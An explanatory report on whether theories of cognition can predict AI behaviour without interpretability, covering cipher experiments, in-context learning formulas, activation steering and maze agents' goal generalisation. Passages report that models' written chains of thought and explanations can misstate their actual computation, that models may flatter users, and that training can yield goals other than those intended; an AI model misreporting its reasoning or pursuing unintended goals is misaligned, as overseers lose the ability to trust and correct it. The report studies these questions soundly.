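# Whether general theories of cognition can predict AI behaviour without reading internal representations

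## The question and the terms it needs

Developers write a procedure that trains a modern AI system on data, rather than specifying its behaviour in advance, so they have to predict or find out what the trained system does in a new situation. One way to predict this is interpretability, which covers methods that explain a model by inspecting or altering the numbers inside it. Another is to apply a general theory of cognition, which uses few variables to predict the behaviour of many systems from their task, training or aims. It is an open question how well such a theory can predict a model's behaviour without information about the model's internals.

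The question is also practical, because reading a model's internal representations is slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that it took a few hours of human effort to understand what the method showed, even on prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A working theory would take far less effort to use, and some people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) want one before anyone builds much stronger systems.

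### How training produces behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. It consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. For each input, every unit computes a number, called its activation, from the numbers that reach it. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations are computed anew for each input.

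Four ingredients define the training of such a network, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. There is an architecture, written f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. There is a dataset. There is an objective L(θ), usually called the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the data. And there is a learning rule, in its simplest form

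θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then shifts each weight in the opposite direction, in proportion to that rise, and repeats. The constant η sets the size of the step.

The training pipeline is the whole sequence of data, objectives and stages used to train a model. For a language model, the first stage is pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this stage as weeks or months of computation over billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct.

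Developers do not write rules for recognising a face or answering a question about geography. The network finds its own patterns. In an image model, for example, the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones whole faces. A learned pattern in the weights or activations is an internal representation if it carries information that the network uses. The definition requires use because a network can contain information that does not affect its output. Anthropic's researchers tested for use directly by asking Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, finding the activity that stood for Texas, and replacing it with the activity for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

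Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, even though people often call these networks black boxes. They say networks are hard to understand because they are complex, with billions of numbers interacting in ways that no one can follow by inspection.

### Written reasoning is output

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text token by token, the same way it generates its answers, so the text is output. It is easy to mistake for an internal representation because it looks like a transcript of the model's thinking.

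Anthropic researchers found that Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. When Claude worked out the sum without writing any steps, it used parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and one that determined the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

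That account was given after the fact. A chain of thought written before the answer can affect it, because the model reads its own text as it continues. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information flows between a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, the information that decides the answer travels P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, it can also go directly from P to A, so C may be plausible without affecting the answer. Faithfulness therefore requires that C contain enough information to yield the answer and that the model depend on C. Reading alone can hardly establish this dependence, because a complete and sensible argument looks the same whether or not the model relied on it.

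Models vary in how much their computation depends on the reasoning they write out. The evidence reviewed in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) suggests that they depend on it more when a problem requires more computation or when they have been trained for reasoning, while large models without such training tend to bypass it. The survey of earlier work in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) is also mixed. It reports that reasoning tends to be faithful where the model needs it to perform well, but that models also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A chain of thought can therefore be good, sometimes very good, evidence about a model's computation. It is still behaviour, so reading it is a black-box method, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods use the model's weights or activations.

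### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels, and used a cash register as one of his examples. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models.

The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, that paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and that returning an item cancels its price. Together, these expectations identify the operation as addition. Anyone who knows this can predict the total without opening the machine. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying.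 The implementation level concerns what physically carries out those steps, which might be cogs, transistors or a child with a pencil.

| Level | Question | Cash register | Ways to study a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would the ideal solution be? | Addition, given what shoppers expect of a bill | Reasoning from the training objective; comparison with an ideal such as probability theory |
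| Algorithmic | With what representations and steps? | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Patterns of error, judgements of similarity, word associations |
| Implementation | In what material? | Cogs or transistors | Inspecting and altering activations |

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a helix and add by manipulating the helices of the two numbers, a procedure that shop tills don't use. A theory of addition describes both the till and the models when they add correctly. But different procedures tend to fail in different ways, so a theory that stops at the computational level may predict a system's successes well and its failures badly.

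General theories of cognition mostly belong at the computational level, while interpretability starts from the implementation and works upward. Researchers disagree about how to study the algorithmic level between them. Ku and colleagues use behavioural experiments like those psychologists run. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that a trained network can't be explained at this level without interpretability. Without it, they argue, a researcher can only say that the network's activation vectors are its representations and that running the network is its algorithm, which is true of every network and so explains nothing about any particular one. They add that earlier attempts to apply Marr's scheme described the learning process, with the learning rule as the algorithm, and so did not explain what the trained network does.

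The scheme also fits neural networks less neatly than it fits tills. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that the same weights are both the procedure and the material. Some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind also doubt that every behaviour has a functional explanation. If they are right, a model does some things that no analysis of its task will predict.

### What makes a theory of cognition general

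The phrase "general theory of cognition" could cover almost anything, so this report uses it only for theories that apply to many systems, use few variables, and let their users commit to a prediction before observing the behaviour in question.

Expected utility theory is a good example of a general theory. A few axioms about rational choice imply that a rational agent picks the action a with the highest Σ p(o|a)·u(o), where p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o given that action and u(o) is the outcome's worth to the agent. The theory applies to anything that makes choices, needs only probabilities and utilities, and is specific enough to be proved wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that it fails as a description of people, whose choices systematically violate the axioms. A theorist could have avoided that result by filling in the utilities after seeing each choice, but then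 the theory would have predicted nothing.

Scaling laws come close to qualifying. A scaling law is a curve that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation used to train it, for instance L(N) ≈ E + A/N^α, where N is the number of weights and researchers fit E, A and α to models they have already trained. Researchers can extend the curve to a larger N to forecast a model's loss before anyone trains it, using very few variables. But loss measures only average error on text. Two models with equal loss may differ in whether they flatter their users or refuse a dangerous request, and the curve does not predict those differences. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with Kepler's and Boyle's laws as simple empirical regularities. They hope for a "learning mechanics" that would derive such regularities from first principles, sacrifice detail for insight and be explicit about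 where it fails. That would be a general theory, but it would also cover the internals, since they want it to describe hidden representations and final weights as well as performance.

Analogies fall short for a different reason. The best known in this field compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the humans it produced generally do not want to spread their genes. They want tasty food, and even prefer frozen ice cream to melted ice cream. Similarly, training that rewards one thing might produce a system that wants other things that happened to accompany it.

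People who work on alignment debated this comparison online in 2023. Critics objected that evolution only sets up the brain, which then learns from experience. A person comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, so they thought learning within a lifetime was a closer match to training a network. Some said that even a modest knowledge of deep learning is a better guide than the analogy, and asked what the analogy had ever predicted besides doom. Its defenders replied that humans are the only known agents with human-level ability, and that they had meant the comparison to show only that selecting for something need not produce a creature that wants it. A few argued that evolution and training are more closely related, because mutation and selection in very small steps amount to a gradient step. Others thought this equivalence depended too heavily on simplifying assumptions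 to mean much.

The modest defence seems right, but accepting it means granting most of the critics' points. A single case proves that an outcome is possible, not how likely it is. The analogy also lacks a rule for which features of evolution carry over to training, so two people can start from it and reach opposite forecasts. Until someone supplies that rule, the analogy can suggest hypotheses but not test them.

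### What a theory may use with the internals closed

Theories that predict a model's behaviour without examining its weights or activations can use the task, the training pipeline or observed behaviour. The least demanding theories use only the task. For example, if a model learned to predict text, a forecaster can expect it to do better when the right answer is a common phrase than when it is a rare one. Other theories use the training pipeline, including which examples the model was trained on, in what order, and which outputs were rewarded. This information is hard to get outside the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data and development pipelines as limited and inconsistent. A theory can also extrapolate from observed behaviour, such as past answers, error rates and chains of thought, to situations nobody has tried. Such a theory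 commits to a prediction in advance only if it predicts behaviour that was not used to build it.

All of this is data, sometimes a great deal of it, so predictions made "without internals" can still be based on evidence. The term also does not restrict how researchers arrived at the theory. They might discover a rule by taking small networks apart and then apply it to a large one whose weights nobody has inspected.

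### Behaviourism and the cognitive revolution

Psychology had a similar dispute. Behaviourism, the dominant school in the 1950s and early 1960s, tried to explain human behaviour entirely through stimulus and response, without reference to mental states. It could not account for how people acquire language, form concepts, solve problems or hold things in working memory. The cognitive revolution of the 1960s replaced it with theories of mental representation and information processing. Davies and Khakzar see most deep learning research as stuck in the behaviourist stage, and interpretability as its chance of a similar revolution. They regard behavioural study as complementary and do not propose to give it up.

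The same history also supports the other side, because psychologists inferred those representations largely from behaviour, including reaction times and judgements of similarity. In a classic experiment that Ku and colleagues recount, participants reacted faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". Psychologists explained this with a network of linked concepts in which singing attaches directly to canaries and flying attaches to birds, one step further away. Listeners rate two musical tones as less alike the further apart they are, except that similarity rises again at the octave, and a helix fits these ratings best. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, gave ratings that fit a helix too. Marr himself abandoned one algorithm for how the brain gets depth from two eyes because experiments on human perception gave evidence against it.

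Behavioural methods can also reveal associations that a model doesn't express when asked about them directly. GPT-4 gave cautious answers when asked whether women are poor at management, and advised against stereotyping. But when researchers had it assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave home, parent and wedding to Julia and office, management and salary to Ben.

Behaviourism failed, then, because it refused to allow internal states into the theory. Psychologists in the 1960s did not settle whether a theorist must also observe those states, because they had few means of observing them. Inferring the states from behaviour was the best they could do. That precedent is weak for researchers who have a network's weights, because they can record any activation and change it to see what happens. An outsider studying a commercial model without its weights or training data is much closer to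 the psychologists' position.

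## Predictions from the task a system was trained on

Psychologists who could not observe mental states could either infer them from behaviour or start from the problem that a mind has to solve. John Anderson set out the second approach, which he called rational analysis, in 1990. A researcher describes a system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computation. The researcher then works out the best solution under those conditions and predicts that the system will come close to it.

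The prediction covers errors as well as successes. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* gives the example of estimating how long someone will live. A sensible estimate is based on typical lifespans, so it will usually be close but too low for the rare person who reaches 110. Anyone who knows the typical lifespans can predict both outcomes without knowing how the brain forms the estimate.

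McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Their comparison from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again. It does better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. For a language model, the goal is to predict the next word, the environment is internet text, and the computational limits are those of a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They left post-training out of the analysis, conjecturing that pre-training shapes a model more because it lasts much longer.

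### Why improbable answers should be harder

People also use language models for tasks other than continuing a text, such as decoding a shift cipher. This cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Only one decoding is right, however common or rare that sort of sentence is. McCoy and colleagues predicted that how common it is would still affect language models' performance.

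Their argument starts from the fact that a next-word predictor looks for the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

P(input | output), the likelihood, measures how well the coded text fits a proposed decoding. P(output), the prior, is the probability of the decoding as a piece of text, regardless of the input. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior would not matter. A trained network probably doesn't estimate the likelihood perfectly and gives some wrong answers a small likelihood, so the prior affects which answer ranks highest.

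A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the right decoding is an odd sentence and a wrong one is an ordinary sentence, and a network gives them likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.001 respectively. If the ordinary sentence is 10,000 times as probable as text, the odds favor it by about 11 to 1. If both are equally probable as text, the odds favor the right decoding by 900 to 1.

This derivation is at Marr's computational level, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model calculates the two terms separately. They predict that improbable sentences will be harder for models to decode than probable ones, but not impossible. They also predict that a model should do worse on a rare task than on a common one of equal complexity, because its training data contained fewer examples of it.

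### Ciphers, from GPT-4 to reasoning models

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to get very improbable text such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" On a shift cipher with a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one.

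The results for rare tasks were starker. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts are 1, which writers use to explain how the cipher works, 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 13, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A person who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would be unlikely to fail at a shift of 2. GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

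A comparison of sorting tasks helps to rule out that the rare tasks were just harder. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%, and web text mentions reverse alphabetical order about 150 times less often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well into ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which web text mentions about equally often.

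GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which does not fit the prediction, because 13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published the data. The accuracy of predictions based on task frequency is therefore limited by how much the forecaster knows about the model's training data.

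In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before answering. The rarity of a task now had little effect on accuracy. When asked to form acronyms from the second letter of each word, GPT-4 had scored only 3%, while o1-preview scored 99.9%. But o1-preview was still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

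Tasks can differ in difficulty even when a model scores nearly perfectly on both, so McCoy and colleagues also made some of the tests harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview again did better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the answer was improbable, and a much longer one for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it got nearly all of both right. So a model that no longer makes errors may still need more computation where the theory predicts difficulty, and for stronger models the length of the reasoning may be a better measure than accuracy.

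McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with their approach, since o1 was trained to reason and probably also to predict text. This is reasonable, but the approach has no rule for how much each kind of training counts, so it predicted only the direction of the differences. Their size had to be measured by experiment, and an effect half as large would have fit the approach about as well.

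Evidence from 2025 is less direct. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 36% of the items labelled "natural" and 20% of those labelled "random" exactly right at a shift of 12, in the condition where it did best. The other models in that comparison got none right. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that all its models, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained for reasoning, made many errors on names with two of its ciphers. This fits the theory, because names are harder to guess than ordinary words, but it would also fit other explanations, such as trouble with how a model splits an unfamiliar name into tokens.

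### Memorising and generalising

Predicting the size of an effect is easier in a small network whose training data the researcher controls completely. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used such networks to study in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt its predictions to its prompt without changing its weights. They trained Transformers on three kinds of problem: drawing balls from urns, fitting a line to noisy data, and classifying items.

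The urns are the simplest. Each urn contains several kinds of ball in fixed proportions. In training, the network receives sequences of draws, each from one of D urns, and learns to predict the next ball. There are two good ways to do this:

- A memorising solution stores the proportions of all D training urns. It calculates how likely each urn is to have produced the draws so far and averages the urns' proportions accordingly.
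- A generalising solution ignores the training urns and counts. If n_k of the n draws so far were of kind k, and there are m kinds, it gives kind k a probability of (n_k + 1)/(n + m).

Suppose the balls are red or blue, and there are two training urns, one with 60% red balls and one with 20%. The network has received four reds in a row. The 60% urn produces this with probability 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 and the 20% urn with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so the memorising solution puts about 99% of its weight on the 60% urn and predicts another red with probability 0.595. The generalising solution predicts red with probability (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.833. Memorising works better as long as the draws come from a training urn, but generalising would work better on a new urn whose balls are almost all red.

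### The trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues predict the network's output as a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions, M for memorising and G for generalising:

output = σ(η)·M + (1 − σ(η))·G.

The function σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The number η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising, after N steps of training on D tasks:

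η(N, D) = γN^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

The term before the minus sign is the evidence from training. ΔL is the average loss on the training data from generalising minus the average loss from memorising. The evidence grows with N, but more slowly than N, because the exponent 1 − α reflects the diminishing returns in scaling laws.

The part after the minus sign is a penalty for complexity. It depends on the Kolmogorov complexity K of each solution, which is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that, before any evidence, a network favours each solution in proportion to 2^(−K^β), so solutions with longer programs are less likely. The penalty is the difference between K^β for memorising and K^β for generalising, multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2. Nobody can compute K exactly, so they compressed the code and stored data for each solution with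 four standard compression programs and used the size of the smallest file as an estimate. The file for memorising has to contain every training urn, so it grows with D.

To continue the example with invented values, suppose α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.05 and the penalty is 10. After four reds, the predicted output changes with training as follows.

| Training steps N | Evidence | η | Weight on memorising | Predicted probability of red |
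|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.83 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.60 |

The network first generalises because that is simpler, and later memorises because that fits the training data better. Other researchers had already observed this change and named it transient generalisation. The two solutions have equal weight when the evidence equals the penalty, at N* = (10/0.05)² = 40,000 steps. If a larger collection of urns doubled the penalty to 20 and left ΔL unchanged, N* would be 160,000. The theory therefore predicts that more varied training data delays memorising more than proportionally.

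### How well the predictions held up, and where they failed

For each of 72 sets of conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three numbers, α, β and γ, to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs, without using the networks' weights. They fitted on 80% of the combinations of N and D and tested on the rest.

The predictions closely matched the networks' outputs for both the fitted and the unseen combinations. They explained 97% of the variance on line fitting (a mean R² of 0.97), agreed with 92% of the networks' classifications, and had a mean rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs on the urns. The calculated weight on memorising also correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of which solution the network's outputs were closer to. Memorising was also delayed as predicted, although the last two observed crossover points deviated from the predicted curve.

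The theory does not work at the start of training, when it would imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two solutions describes the network well. The theory also implies that a network will eventually memorise completely if that lowers the loss, but networks trained with a constant step size levelled off before that point. Gradually reducing the step size sometimes brought them closer to the theory. On line fitting, this worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but failed with one of 5,000, although the formula does not include warm-up length.

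In three of the classification conditions, the networks memorised when there were few items to learn. The theory did not predict this, because the compressed files for the memorising and generalising solutions were about the same size. The researchers then multiplied the size of the generalising solution's code by five in those conditions, and the theory fit well. Because they made this change after seeing the behaviour, those three conditions are weak evidence for the theory.

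The most important limit is that Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from tasks in the training data. They also measured the networks' performance on new tasks, which rose and fell as the theory suggests it would, but they left extending the formula to out-of-distribution cases for later work.

### Extending the theory to language models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied a similar formula to language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They also used the formula to predict the effect of activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. They made the vector by averaging a model's activations over prompts that fit a concept and subtracting the average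 over prompts that don't.

In most of their experiments, a model had to say yes or no to statements that a certain kind of person might make, such as someone interested in music. The prompt contained N earlier questions, with answers of the kind that person would give. Bigelow and colleagues treat these examples as evidence for the persona and steering as a change in the model's prior inclination towards it. The log odds that the model answers in character are then

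log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the strength of the steering, b is the model's inclination before any examples or steering, and a is how strongly the model responds to steering. Because the terms add up, steering can replace examples. If b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 (invented values again), the model reaches even odds after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds cuts this to 16. A small push can also change behaviour abruptly when a model is already near even odds, and do almost nothing when it is far away.

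The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the models' behaviour, then predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predicted probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, correlated with its actual probabilities at 0.98. The predicted number of examples needed to reach even odds correlated with the observed number at 0.97. The researchers found similar patterns when a model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences about finance.

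These correlations are impressive, but most of the held-back steering strengths lay between strengths used to fit the formula, which makes them easier to predict than a new kind of case. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than single answers, and it breaks down when steering is too strong. Steering usually worked only at one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. The theory predicts the effect of changing the activations, but someone still needs access to them to build the vector and find a layer where it works.

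### When many solutions fit the training data

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object that knowing the ideal solution to a training problem does little to predict a system's behaviour if many solutions do equally well. Those solutions would give the same outputs on the training data but could differ anywhere else, and people most need predictions for new situations. The same problem arises for a model's goals.

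The objection does little to weaken the prediction about improbable answers. That prediction applies to any solution that estimates the likelihood imperfectly and is still influenced by how probable a text is, so it doesn't matter which of these solutions a network has learned. The prediction is less precise as a result, since McCoy and colleagues predict only which of two cases will be harder.

The objection has more force against the account of the urns. With enough training urns, memorising and generalising give nearly the same predictions on the training data, so ΔL approaches zero and the evidence doesn't favour either. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the network's bias towards simple solutions still favours generalising. As ΔL approaches zero, N* goes to infinity, so the network should keep generalising however long training lasts. In their experiments, networks trained on many tasks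 often kept generalising for all 100,000 steps, although even these moved slowly towards memorising.

This reply works when researchers know the candidate solutions and can rank them by simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues had two candidates and could write both down exactly, but nobody has such a list for a large language model. Their ranking also depends on the length of Python code, and a solution that is short in Python may be complicated for a Transformer. They had to add a factor of five for classification, which suggests that this happens.

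A rational account can also fit behaviour well and still be the wrong explanation. People's estimates of the probability of combined events depart systematically from the laws of probability, and psychologists had explained this as unconscious Bayesian reasoning from past experience. According to Harvard Magazine, researchers then found the same departures in language models, which lack that experience. Tom Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist who worked on the cipher studies, thinks psychologists should therefore look again for a better explanation of the human data.

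The preference for simplicity may also be weaker in larger networks. Wurgaft and colleagues found that β, which sets the strength of the complexity penalty, fell exponentially as they widened part of each layer, and the wider networks memorised more. If this trend continued up to the size of commercial models, which are the systems people most want to predict, simplicity would do less to narrow the possibilities for them than for smaller networks. But the widest of these layers had 512 units, far too few to tell whether the trend continues that far.

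## Predictions from the order and content of training

When many solutions fit a training task equally well, the other stages of training may help a forecaster work out which one a network has learned. Two networks whose training ends with the same task can behave differently outside it because they learned different things earlier, so a theory that covers every stage can use more information to predict behaviour.

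Developmental Cognitive Interpretability, a research programme launched in 2026, aims to build theories of this kind. It models how cognitive constructs change over the course of training. A cognitive construct is a goal, belief or preference that a theorist posits to explain behaviour, whether or not anyone has located it inside the system. Despite the programme's name, its predictions don't require anyone to inspect weights or activations. They rest on four assumptions:

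1. A system's behaviour has some structure even out-of-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those of its training or testing.
2. A small number of constructs captures that structure.
3. Information about training predicts those constructs, without any data from the trained system itself.
4. Researchers can learn the links from training to constructs, and from constructs to behaviour, by studying similar systems, and these links carry over to new pipelines and new situations.

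The first two could hold without the third. A system's preferences might be orderly but depend on its random initial weights, in which case someone would have to observe each system after training to learn what it prefers.

### Maze agents and their preferences

The first test of the programme used small agents in mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 298 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Some agents had one stage of training and others had two, usually with different goals. For some agents, the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing.

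Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either, within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 pairings. Agents trained without distractors had never met two objects at once, so they could easily have behaved erratically. They could also have pursued whatever resembled their latest goal.

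To find out whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This reduces 276 pairings to 24 scores per agent. It cannot represent an agent that tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, so it would fit badly if such circles were common. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings picked the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining ones, leaving out near-ties.

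That result supports the first two assumptions but does not test the third, because the scores came from watching each agent choose. A forecast from training would have to produce those scores before anyone tested the agent.

The scores also showed that preferences depended on training history. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after a second stage that didn't involve them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it otherwise would have. In these cases, reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the agents' final preferences. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

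### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for forecasting these preferences, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of an agent's 4.8 million weights. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Given objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a is

P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

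where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The value of an object is v = φ·Sw, where φ is a list of ones and zeros that describes the object and w is a list of ten numbers that change during training. S is a table called the saliency matrix. It sets how readily the agent learns to value each feature, and it can also make training on one feature raise or lower the value of another.

The simulation repeatedly adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach its training goal, with a bonus of strength τ for keeping its choices uncertain. The bonus stops the goal's value from growing without limit. The two pressures balance when the value equals 1/τ, which works as a target. If there is no distractor and the simulation runs until it settles, the result is

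w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_goal) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²]·Sᵀφ.

The expression in round brackets is the shortfall, the difference between the target and the goal's current value. Training makes up the shortfall by raising the values of the goal's own features, with larger increases for more salient features. Geometrically, this projects w onto the nearest point at which the goal's value equals the target.

Brown and Young note the resemblance to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. In what psychologists call blocking, an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food.

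Invented numbers can illustrate the same effect in the maze. Suppose every shape has a saliency of 2 and every colour has a saliency of 1, no feature affects another, the target is 4, and all values start at zero. A feature's share of the shortfall is proportional to the square of its saliency, so the shape gets four fifths and the colour gets one fifth.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of red diamond | Value of red cross |
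|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.44 | 3.2 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 4 |

After the first stage, a blue diamond is worth 3.2 and a red cross 0.8. If the agent reaches one of them, it reaches the blue diamond with probability σ(3.2 − 0.8) = 0.92. In the second stage, the red cross starts 3.2 below its target of 4. Training raises it to 4 by adding 0.64 to the value of red and 2.56 to the value of cross. The increase for red also raises the red diamond, the agent's old goal, to 4.64. The agent therefore still prefers the red diamond to the red cross, with probability 0.65.

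In the reverse order, the red cross would end at 4.64 and the red diamond at 4. If the diamond were blue, the two goals would share no feature, and the final values would be the same in either order. This matches what Brown and Young observed in their agents.

The fitted saliencies were less regular than the invented ones. Crosses had by far the strongest effect. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest effect of any training-goal feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but red was more salient than diamond, and the real agent trained on red diamonds mostly went for red objects.

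### How good the forecasts were

The method has 57 hyperparameters, which are settings that stay fixed while the simulation runs. They are τ, a common starting value for w, and 55 entries of S. All 298 agents share them. Brown and Young chose them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p̂ log(p̂/p), which measures how far the predicted probabilities p of the three outcomes are from the observed frequencies p̂ and is zero when they match.

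They compared the method with simpler rivals, fitting each one to all the pipelines, to three quarters of them, or to one-stage pipelines only.

| Method | Fitted to everything | Tested on held-out pipelines | Fitted to one stage, tested on two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
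| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The loss hardly rises on held-out pipelines, so the method did not just memorise the agents it was fitted to. Hyperparameters fitted only to one-stage agents still gave half the loss of a uniform guess on two-stage agents, which is direct evidence for the fourth assumption, at least in mazes. Any method that adds up feature values can reach a loss of 0.125 at best, and only by fitting separate values to each agent's observed choices. Latent policy gradients achieve most of the possible reduction in loss from the training history.

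Excluding cases where the agent reached neither object, the method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred 79.03% of the time, compared with 71.69% for the version that uses only the last stage of training. Brown and Young report 87.71% when the prediction includes the option of reaching neither. These figures come from data used to fit the method. The scores fitted to each agent's behaviour were 89.73% accurate on pairings they had not been fitted to, so observing some of an agent's choices predicted the rest better than knowing how it was trained.

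On held-out pipelines, the rival model that ignores the order of training has a loss only 0.002 higher, which is less than the standard error. This is awkward for a theory about development. The gap widens to 0.017 with hyperparameters fitted to one-stage agents. This comparison is cleaner because one-stage training has no order to ignore, so the two versions should start from the same fit. Order does seem to matter, but most of the variation in preferences comes from which goals an agent had rather than their sequence. Brown and Young acknowledge this and suggest that their formula may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

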